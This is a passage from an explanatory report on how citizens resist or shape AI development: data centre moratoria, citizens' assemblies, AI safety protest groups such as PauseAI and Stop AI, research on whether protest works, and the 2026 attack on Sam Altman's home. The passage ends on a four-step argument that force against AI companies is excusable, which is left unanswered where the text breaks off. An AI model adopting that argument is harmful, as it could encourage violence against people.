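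A utility commission, a state body that regulates power companies, made the electricity decision. These commissions often decide who pays for the new power lines and plants that a data centre needs. Residents can comment, and groups that represent customers can usually join a case as formal parties, though they need lawyers and experts to be effective. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered large new data centres in one company's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule protects households from paying for unused power lines and discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may never build.

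### How many projects have residents stopped?

The usual figures on blocked and delayed data centers come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells its detailed findings. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. In the next three months the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), though these were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

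The totals are hard to interpret because they combine blocked and delayed projects. A hearing that delays a $5 billion campus by three months adds as much to the dollar total as a permanent refusal. The fall from 75 to 45 also doesn't prove that opposition weakened. Developers may have avoided hostile towns, and a moratorium that stops a company from applying leaves no project to count.

Several places have adopted such moratoria before receiving a proposal. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives these examples from the summer:

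| Place | Length of moratorium | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superior, Wisconsin | 1 year | Google had proposed a $2 billion project in the next town |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | County wanted time to write land-use rules |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 6 months | Developers had approached neighbouring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Until 2031 | Officials worried about the water supply |

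Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026. New York's governor imposed one on very large data centres, while Maine's governor vetoed one that the legislature had passed.

Public opinion has moved the same way, with opposition rising between Annenberg's two surveys. In October, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) found that 78% of 2,980 Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, including 88% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans. On this subject, 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. That distrust may help explain why people would rather have the decision made in their own town.

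Developers can respond by offering a town tax revenue, suing it, building their own power plant or asking the state to override local rules. A private power plant can create new opponents, though, especially if it burns gas.

### Does refusing a data centre reduce the risk from AI?

A single refusal may only move the building. Superior's moratorium covers Superior, and Google's proposed site is across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Suppose a developer needs one site and each town has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If it applies to three towns, its chance of at least one approval is

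1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If each town instead has a 90% chance of refusing, the same three applications have only a 27% chance of winning at least one approval, and the developer would need 22 for a 90% chance. Scattered refusals therefore do little more than delay a developer, but widespread ones could limit how much gets built. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) argues that ballot restrictions could substantially reduce AI capacity. Developers' real odds are probably better than in this example, because they can look for places, including abroad, that want the jobs and taxes.

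Even a national shortage of data centres would be an imprecise way to make AI safer. The same building might be used to train a frontier model, answer homework questions or stream films, and a zoning board can't know how it will be used in five years. A company short of computing power might cut back on serving customers before it cut back on training. It might also spend less on safety research. But if larger training runs produce more dangerous models, slower construction would give governments more time to write rules, which would help Ruth only if they used that time.

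Residents are mostly not trying to slow AI down. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the November votes to concern about electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. Mahoney sees the disputes as part of a longer struggle by Black communities, such as those near Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis, over who has to live with industrial pollution. Companies could meet many of these objections with cheaper power and cleaner sites, without changing the models they release.

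Local opposition could still affect AI policy indirectly. A company that needs permits in hundreds of towns has a reason to care about its reputation, and members of Congress notice when their voters fill a local hearing.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly lets ordinary people consider AI risk directly. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other respects. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, discuss what they heard over several days and vote on recommendations. Companies can't buy seats, and members have far more time to think than people answering a poll.

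In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its government convened a citizens' assembly of 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on European AI policy. Governments were free to ignore its report. An assembly has power only when someone with authority agrees to act on its advice. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law, and the government then called a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote. Ruth can ask her representatives to convene an assembly on AI testing, but she couldn't volunteer for it, because a lottery would choose the members.

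## Do people turn to protest when other channels fail?

Pull the Plug, a British campaign group, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out what they decide. The group says in its *About Us* that it will set up an assembly itself if ministers prefer industry lobbyists to citizens. It also leads marches. A natural explanation is that people protested because officials ignored them.

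The claim is that people turn to demonstrations or civil disobedience because other channels, such as voting, writing letters or suing, have failed. If this is true, protest should be more common in places where people have less access to those channels. Protest should also increase after a channel closes, and the people with the least access should be the most likely to protest.

Asking marchers why they came can't show whether being ignored makes people more likely to protest. Suppose 10,000 people write to their representatives about AI and get no reply, and 100 of them later join a march. Another 1,000 people get a meeting, and 30 of them march. Of the 130 marchers, 77% could truthfully say their representative had ignored them, even though people who got a meeting were three times as likely to march.

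### Protest in 43 American cities

The political scientist Peter Eisinger compared two explanations of protest. In the first, people protest out of frustration, so the most closed cities should have the most protest. In the second, they protest out of impatience, when a city's government has begun to listen but change is slower than they hoped. Protest would then peak in cities between the two extremes, because people in very closed cities expect it to fail or fear the police, and people in very open cities don't need it.

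Eisinger gave no formula for this curve, but a simple one produces the same shape. Let *x* be a city's openness, from 0 to 1. Frustration is 1 − *x*, and hope of a response is *x*. If people need both before they will protest, the amount of protest depends on *x*(1 − *x*):

| Openness | Frustration alone | Frustration × hope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
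| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The two explanations differ most in their predictions for closed cities. If openness rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the explanation based on frustration alone predicts that protest will fall, while the curve predicts that it will more than double.

*The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger, 1972; final version 1973) counts protests in 43 cities from May to October 1968. Eisinger's assistants read newspapers from each city for those months and found 120 protests against local government, most often over schools. Eisinger left out riots, and 113 of the protests were peaceful.

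Cities with some signs of an open political system had more protests. One sign was having an elected mayor, who has to please voters, rather than a professional city manager, who answers to the council. Of the 17 cities with mayors, 65% had three or more protests, compared with 31% of the 26 cities with managers. Black residents also protested more where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common in cities with some signs of a closed system, such as a high crime rate, which Eisinger took as evidence that the government was failing. The cities with the most protests had elected mayors but chose their councils in citywide votes, which make it harder for a minority to win seats.

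These results are evidence against the simple claim, but weaker evidence for the whole curve. Having a mayor explained only 12% of the variation in protest, while city size explained about 21%. Eisinger also doubted that any American city was fully open, so the part of the curve that describes fully open cities rests mostly on theory. And data from a single summer can't show what happens when a city closes a channel that used to be open.

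Later research on political opportunity structure, the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to be heard, has had mixed results. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) listed 11 studies that had tested theories of political opportunity against other theories. Five supported them, four didn't, and two had mixed results. The studies measured different things, including riots, club membership and new laws, and they defined "opportunity" differently.

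The best support for the claim that people turn to protest when other channels fail comes from Meyer's work on the American movement against nuclear weapons. Its activists most easily attracted wide support when government policy looked hostile and the usual routes to influence seemed shut. When a president welcomed them to the White House, visible protest faded. Meyer suggests that well-connected groups, such as middle-class peace campaigners, protest only when they are pushed out of ordinary politics, while groups that officials have long ignored need some encouragement first. The same degree of openness could therefore reduce protest by one group and increase it by another.

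### Nuclear power in four democracies

Closed channels may affect how people protest more than how much they protest. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the movements against nuclear power in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. The movements had similar aims, but Kitschelt judged the Swedish and American political systems more open to new demands than the French and West German ones. Opponents in the more open systems mostly used elections, hearings, lawsuits and referendums, while those in the less open systems turned more often to confrontation, such as occupying building sites.

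The pattern had exceptions. In 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, although the United States was one of the open countries.

Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues later compared four European countries, in work that Meyer summarises, and separated the amount of protest from its form more clearly. Switzerland, where citizens can force national referendums, had by far the most political activity for its population, but most of it was conventional. France had the fewest protest events and the most confrontational and violent ones. If closed channels simply caused more protest, the French would have protested more than the Swiss.

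However, it is hard to judge how open a country is. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* groups Germany with Sweden and Switzerland, because German opponents could use the courts and the federal system to delay nuclear plants. Kitschelt considered West Germany closed, and noted that no appeal court there or in the United States had ever permanently revoked a nuclear plant's licence. German courts gave opponents a hearing, but much less power to change the result. A researcher who counts a hearing as openness will reach a different conclusion from one who requires power over the result.

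### People who do more of everything

Another group of theories, known as resource mobilisation, focuses on the resources protesters have rather than on what they lack. Discontent is common and protest is rare, so the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that a movement's growth depends heavily on money, organisers and outside support. Even if thousands of people are already angry, someone has to choose a route for a march, talk to the police and tell everyone where to meet.

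Individuals need resources too. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explains political participation by people's time, money and civic skills, such as running a meeting, speaking to a room full of people or writing a persuasive letter. People pick up these skills at work, in clubs and at church, and can use them for almost any kind of politics. *The Political Logic of Political Participation*, by Rosenstone and Hansen, adds that people with higher incomes can afford to do more of everything.

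In *Racial Differences in Protest Participation*, Eisinger (1974) used surveys of Black and white residents of Milwaukee to challenge the view that people protest because they lack the means to do anything more conventional. In *More social movements or fewer?*, Goldstone (2004) argued that protest is usually one of several methods that politically active people use together. He accepted that the movements for civil rights and women's rights tried to win power for people who lacked it, but thought they were not typical. If he is right, protesters should often be the same people who vote, donate and write letters.

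Protest also does not seem to make up for unequal access to other political channels. Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2013) found that affluent and well-educated Americans have the advantage in both traditional and unconventional politics. Their evidence did not support the hope that social movements make political voice more equal.

### Believing that government listens

Political scientists use the term *external efficacy* for a person's belief that government responds to people like them. If people turn to protest when other channels fail, then people with low external efficacy should protest. But someone who thinks officials never respond to anything has no reason to direct a protest at them.

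The two ideas fit together if people think officials ignore letters but notice crowds. The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1968 that people are most ready to act when they distrust the government but are confident in their own political ability. Forty years later, the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 results on collective action and found that people were more likely to take part if they believed their group could succeed. Eisinger also mentions survey data in which frequent protesters were more likely than occasional ones to think that protest works, though they might have come to believe this by taking part.

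Distrust is too common to explain who protests about AI. Two-thirds of Americans, or about 180 million adults, have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, according to Pew. This doubt is close to low external efficacy, though not identical, since a government can be responsive and incompetent. In October, organisers held rallies against unregulated AI in 50 cities and campuses. Even if each had drawn an average of 240 people, the total would be 12,000, or one in 15,000 of those who distrust the government on AI.

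### The groups that protest about AI

Public protest came late to AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how, for years, people who worried about dangerous AI mostly took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. PauseAI, which started in 2023 to campaign for a pause in frontier AI development, forbids its members to break the law in its name.

Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and accepts civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and let the police arrest them. PauseAI and Stop AI face the same companies and, in the United States, the same government, so the openness of the American political system can't explain why Stop AI breaks the law while PauseAI obeys it.

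In September 2025 a few people in San Francisco, London and India went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office and demanded that the company stop developing human-level AI until safety measures and regulation were in place, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him because only people who come every day and are "actually being annoying" put pressure on a company.

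Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group and PauseAI organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that people marched for many different reasons, including worries about extinction, data centres' water use and illustrators' livelihoods.

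The American walkout took place on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable, the group that organised the walkout, had launched only that August. Its founders, who were climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups, wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits.

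Two London demonstrations followed. On 21 November PauseAI called for a moratorium on advanced AI until there were safety checks that outsiders could verify. On 5 December Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in the Telugu report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, says the marchers feared for jobs and expected AI to widen inequality. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

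The crowds have grown but are still small. The first row below comes from an interview with Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

| Date | Protest | Crowd | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, outside Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
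| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable, outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds | Mills |

The February count is the most reliable of the large ones. Pull the Plug reported 500 attendees that day, including those at a discussion meeting after the march. The November figure comes from a small AI news site that doesn't report who did the counting.

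### Did the groups try other channels first?

The movement as a whole lobbied before it marched, and some of what it won, such as President Biden's AI order, didn't last. Transformer also points to Leading the Future's election fund of more than $100 million as a reason mobilising large numbers of people began to look more attractive. This order of events fits the claim that people turn to protest when other channels fail, and Meyer's idea that well-connected groups do so when ordinary politics stops working for them.

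But the groups kept working through ordinary politics after they started marching. In December 2025, PauseAI UK proposed and helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety. It sent a memo to every member of Parliament and drafted some of the speeches, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The group then worked on amendments to a cybersecurity bill. In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament and marched through London.

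People who use the courts have also joined the marches. Rachael Kent, who won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke at the February protest. Duncan McCann joined the one in December. He leads technology work at the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings lawsuits. In Virginia, nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists gathered to oppose data centres, and *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a movement that combines protest with legal means. These examples fit Goldstone's account of protest as one method among several better than the idea that protest is a last resort.

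Activists give mixed reasons for protesting. Pull the Plug comes closest to saying that other channels have failed when it complains that government listens to lobbyists. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* also objects to leaving decisions about AI to "governments and tech companies alone". Trazzi, however, told Transformer that he wanted people to know they had "a voice in our democracy" and could contact their representatives. He apparently thought that channel was open but that too few people used it.

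He was protesting against a company, however, and outsiders have no right to take part in its decisions about what to build. They can do little except try to embarrass the company, so the claim that people turn to protest when other channels fail is most convincing here.

Protest also depends a good deal on resources, as McCarthy and Zald argued. The founders of Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable included experienced organisers from other movements. The sign-up form for the December march let people choose a climate, student, trade union, anti-racist or LGBTQ+ bloc, so the organisers could draw on existing networks. They also arranged buses and a placard-making evening. PauseAI argued in a 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that a movement must build its capacity before a political opportunity arrives. By then it had groups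 in 12 countries but only enough money to last until October.

Nobody seems to have published a survey or systematic interview study of AI protesters. *AI resistance*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, calls for research into the motives and methods of people who resist AI. The existing evidence is mainly protest groups' own statements and interviews by journalists, who tend to talk to organisers and unusually committed members. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, for example, profiles Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics degree on hold to campaign. Better evidence would come from asking both marchers and equally worried people who stayed at home whether they had written to a politician and what happened next.

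### Failed laws or fresh attention?

If people turn to protest when other channels fail, crowds should grow after laws fail. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, but PauseAI's London protest nine months later still drew only a few dozen people. This is weak evidence, because a veto in California may have little effect on protest in London. Britain's own government promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but still had no such law when 300 people marched in February 2026.

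That growth from a few dozen to 300 could therefore fit the claim. But PauseAI also had a new partner with a broader message, and another group was organising protests against data centres across Britain that weekend. Many of the marchers weren't following AI policy closely. Those whom Transformer asked about the week's main AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the US military, hadn't kept up with it. People who don't follow such news are unlikely to march because a particular bill has stalled.

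The next surge had a much clearer cause, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Within days, Foot reported, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign. Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest. No other channel had closed that month, and members of Congress were proposing new AI bills. This fits Eisinger's curve, in which protest grows as a political system starts to open.

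The warnings probably caused both the protests and the bills, so the curve may not show that one led to the other. Attention also produced far more sign-ups than marchers, because an alarming story can fill a mailing list in a week, while getting people to march takes organisation. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most one new supporter in 20 came to the November protest, even if everyone there had joined since September.

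Local hearings and votes make data centres the most open part of AI policy, yet they have also drawn some of the most widespread protest, with rallies in dozens of states. Secrecy does seem to have made people angrier in some cases, such as Project Blue near Tucson. But a noisy building nearby is also easier to protest against than an unreleased model, so openness may not be the main reason for the difference in protest.

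Some people fear that activists will turn to violence if lawful politics fails, but there is too little evidence on AI to support or refute this. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, said that the suspect had been active on the group's public chat server but had never held an official role. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to distance itself from extreme views. Nearly all of the thousands of campaigners have stayed peaceful, and one attacker's case can't show how they respond when lawful politics fails.

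### Letters, resignations, strikes and boycotts

People also object to AI through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Both men have very good access to politicians and newspapers, so the letter is a poor example of outsiders protesting as a last resort. It also came before any major AI safety bill had failed in the United States.

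Employees can object from inside a company, which the public cannot do. In 2018 Google staff circulated a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

AI company staff can also lack a way to raise concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked for an anonymous way to warn boards and regulators, and for the right to speak publicly until one existed. This fits the claim almost exactly, since the signatories went public because a channel was closed and offered to stop if the companies opened another.

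People unhappy with an organization can complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit*. Most workers lose their influence when they leave, but a researcher who leaves a famous AI company may gain influence because reporters want to know why. Coxon's resignation reached far more people than an internal memo could have. Because resigning is expensive, a warning from someone who resigns is more believable, but fewer people will give one.

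The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 fits the claim well, because the writers negotiated before they stopped work. Their union asked for limits on the use of AI in scripts, and the studios offered an annual meeting to discuss technology instead. Talks failed, and the writers went on strike for 148 days, which their union had the money and organisation to sustain. AI was only one of their demands, alongside pay and the number of writers on each show, so it probably wouldn't have caused a strike by itself.

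A boycott is exit by customers and the easiest of these methods to join. Ruth could cancel a chatbot subscription in a minute. The company would lose her monthly fee, but it couldn't tell whether she was protesting or just saving money unless she and others announced their reasons together. People who have never used AI have nothing to cancel. Many others use it through a school, an employer or a phone that someone else set up. Ruth's homework software runs on a model that its maker chose, so she can't boycott that model without persuading her school to change the software.

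## Does protest change opinion or policy?

A march past an AI company's office could help Ruth get her testing rule in several ways. News coverage might make AI a more prominent issue for voters. The size of the crowd might show legislators how strongly people feel. Some onlookers might join the campaign. A group with extreme tactics might make a milder group look reasonable by comparison.

Turnout at a protest can give legislators information that a poll can't. A poll may show that two-thirds of voters want more regulation, but not how many would change their vote over it. Marching takes up most of a Saturday, so people who care a lot are more likely to do it. Suppose a district has 500,000 voters, and a march attracts 1 in 100 of those who would change their vote over AI but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. If 2,000 people would change their vote, about 70 will march. If 20,000 would, about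 250 will. Both crowds are tiny, but the larger one reflects 18,000 more voters who would change their vote, which could matter to a politician in a close race. Turnout is a less reliable guide if organisers bring people in from outside the district.

An unpopular protest can still help the group that held it by attracting recruits. Britain has more than 50 million adults, so a protest that annoyed nearly everyone but won over 1 in 10,000 would bring in over 5,000 people, five times the crowd at PauseAI's largest London march.

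### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that protest can change votes. Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, comparing counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away. He measured the Democratic share of the presidential vote because the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. In counties at least 90% white, peaceful protest nearby raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

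Violence may have broken out in places that were already turning against the Democrats. Wasow used rainfall to address this, because fewer people go out on the streets when it rains. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. If rain that week affected the November vote only by preventing unrest, comparing wet and dry counties is almost as good as assigning the violence at random. He estimated that violence lowered the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain at other times that month, when there was little unrest, had no clear relationship with the vote, which supports his assumption.

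Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests, using a lower estimate of about 2 points for their effect. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

News coverage probably explains much of the difference. Newspapers used terms such as "civil rights" more often when protests were peaceful, and wrote more about police and looting when protesters were violent. When police attacked peaceful marchers, coverage grew but still focused on rights. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

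These findings are only a rough guide to AI. Wasow warns that they may not apply outside ethnically divided democracies, and that a few violent protests might have a different effect from the more than 750 in his period, or no effect. Ryan Enos, who studies the political effects of riots, also urged caution in Stanford Social Innovation Review, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. No party's vote clearly measures support for the AI protesters' cause, and the protesters have nothing as easy to film as police beating peaceful marchers. But reporters would probably still cover violence as a story about public order and give less space to the protesters' demands.

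### Attention without sympathy

Protest can also reduce support for a movement without any violence against people. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its central cause less. They saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists and identified with them less. The dilemma is that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

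Studies of climate protest find that disruption makes activists unpopular, but their results differ on whether it harms the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which disruption reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people turned against the activists without turning against climate action. Joly also found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

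Real protests have sometimes had small positive effects. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* compared Germans' survey answers before and after protests. Concern about climate change rose by about 1 percentage point after marches and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) suggests why experiments and field studies get different results. Participants in an experiment usually read about an unfamiliar group and react at once, perhaps with annoyance. The public hears about real groups many times and may get used to them. Most people probably know little about any AI protest group, so experiments may better predict how they would react to a first blockade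 of an AI company.

### Do radicals help moderates?

An unpopular group could still help its cause by making other groups look moderate, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants first read about a group with either peaceful tactics or radical ones, such as property damage, and with either moderate or radical aims. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

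Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group had used radical tactics, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in both experiments. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates. The group that used radical tactics lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell by 0.95 points on the rating scale, while the moderates' rose by 0.24.

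These results suggest that Stop AI's blockades could make the law-abiding PauseAI look more reasonable, but that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence would have little such effect. However, participants in the experiment read about its two groups within minutes, which made the contrast unusually easy to notice. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by persuading people that the groups are closely linked. PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse because their names are similar.

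Other evidence is mixed. The preprint on extreme climate tactics found no benefit to moderates. A study by Ostarek and colleagues, cited in Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), found that British support for the environmental charity Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% after disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil in 2022. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in such results, but the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability*.

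Any benefit may also be brief and depend on people's politics. Mayrhofer and colleagues used an AI model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised marches, while Last Generation blocked roads. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did readers of left-leaning outlets, but readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last. Worry about AI is still common in both American parties, so a tactic that pleased one side and annoyed the other could lose the movement support it already has.

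### When the public misses the demand

Just Stop Oil may be the closest parallel to AI protest groups. It had few members and wanted a specific policy, an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal projects in Britain. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) analyses three years of press coverage and reports a survey of the public.

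The group was very good at getting attention. In April 2023, its small disruptive protests received more coverage than a climate march hundreds of times larger. But only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. In an unrepresentative survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of the group, but only 7% (17 people) could say roughly what it wanted.

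Still, the protests may have drawn some attention to the issue itself. The number of articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of the group. The government was also making licences a political issue at the time, so the increase can't be attributed to the protests alone. Public support for a ban on new licences fell that summer and later recovered, and general concern about climate change barely changed.

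Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won. The new Labour government had adopted a ban on new North Sea licences, but Labour had already promised one in opposition. Berglund and colleagues say nobody can know whether Labour would have acted differently without the protests. The previous government had used the group to justify tougher laws against protest.

Ruth's demand is even easier to leave out of such coverage. A reporter can explain "no new oil licences" in four words, but explaining independent testing means saying who tests, what they test for and what happens if a model fails. If she blocked a road, many people might learn only that the person delaying them dislikes AI.

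Research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements, cited by Berglund and colleagues, found that protest rarely changed policy on its own but could help when public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. AI protesters have an advantage because most Americans already want more regulation of AI and several members of Congress have written bills. A march could help most by showing those members that some of their voters care enough to attend.

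### What AI protests have achieved so far

Nobody seems to have published a poll or experiment on what the public thinks of AI protesters. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on AI protest, said in 2023 that no significant research existed on whether such protests work, and studied European campaigns against genetically modified crops instead. People worried about AI risk still disagree about tactics. Transformer quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who urged them to copy the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage". A contributor to the discussion *Don't associate AI safety with activism* cited Feinberg and colleagues' experiments as a warning.

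Ordinary polls would probably miss an effect as small as those in Germany. To measure a 1-point change with a margin of error of 1 point, a pollster would need about 19,000 respondents before a protest and another 19,000 after it. Most AI polls have between 1,000 and 5,000. A march may therefore still have had an effect even if polls show no change.

No law on frontier AI or decision by a frontier AI company can clearly be traced to a demonstration. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept building more capable models after the hunger strikes outside their offices in 2025. Protest has had clearer results where decision makers depended on the protesters. Google, which needed its engineers, gave up Project Maven after its own staff protested. Tucson's council members, who needed votes, refused to annex the Project Blue site after residents packed their meetings. OpenAI does not depend in this way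 on most of the people who march past its office.

Companies may respond to protesters without giving them what they want. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported one such response in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*.

### Threats and attacks

A few people have threatened or attacked the AI industry. The most serious known case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. A federal complaint alleges that he meant to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to the headquarters (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). In July a judge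 set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Not every incident has a political motive. Someone fired a gun at Altman's home two days after the first attack, but the authorities linked only the first to hatred of AI. Ellis and colleagues found records of San Francisco police responding to several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. In South Korea, police searched the home of a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him (AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026)). Counting all of these as protest would exaggerate how many people have turned to violence over AI policy.

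The main campaign groups condemned the April attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman. The suspect had posted about 34 messages on the group's public forum over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Stop AI also condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member, Fortune reported. Some commentators still called him a "PauseAI activist", and such confusion could make a radical flank effect hurt moderates.

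San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed no group but asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Warnings of extinction might contribute to violence by a few people, but almost none of the millions of Americans who expect AI to cause extinction have attacked anyone. Campaigners can avoid language that presents individuals as targets without hiding how dangerous they think the technology is.

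### Do closed channels excuse force?

Someone who sympathised with an attack might argue as follows:

1. People may use force to stop someone from killing innocent people if nothing milder will work.
2. AI companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent.
3. The companies' money has closed every lawful way to stop them.
4. Force against the companies or their staff is therefore excusable.

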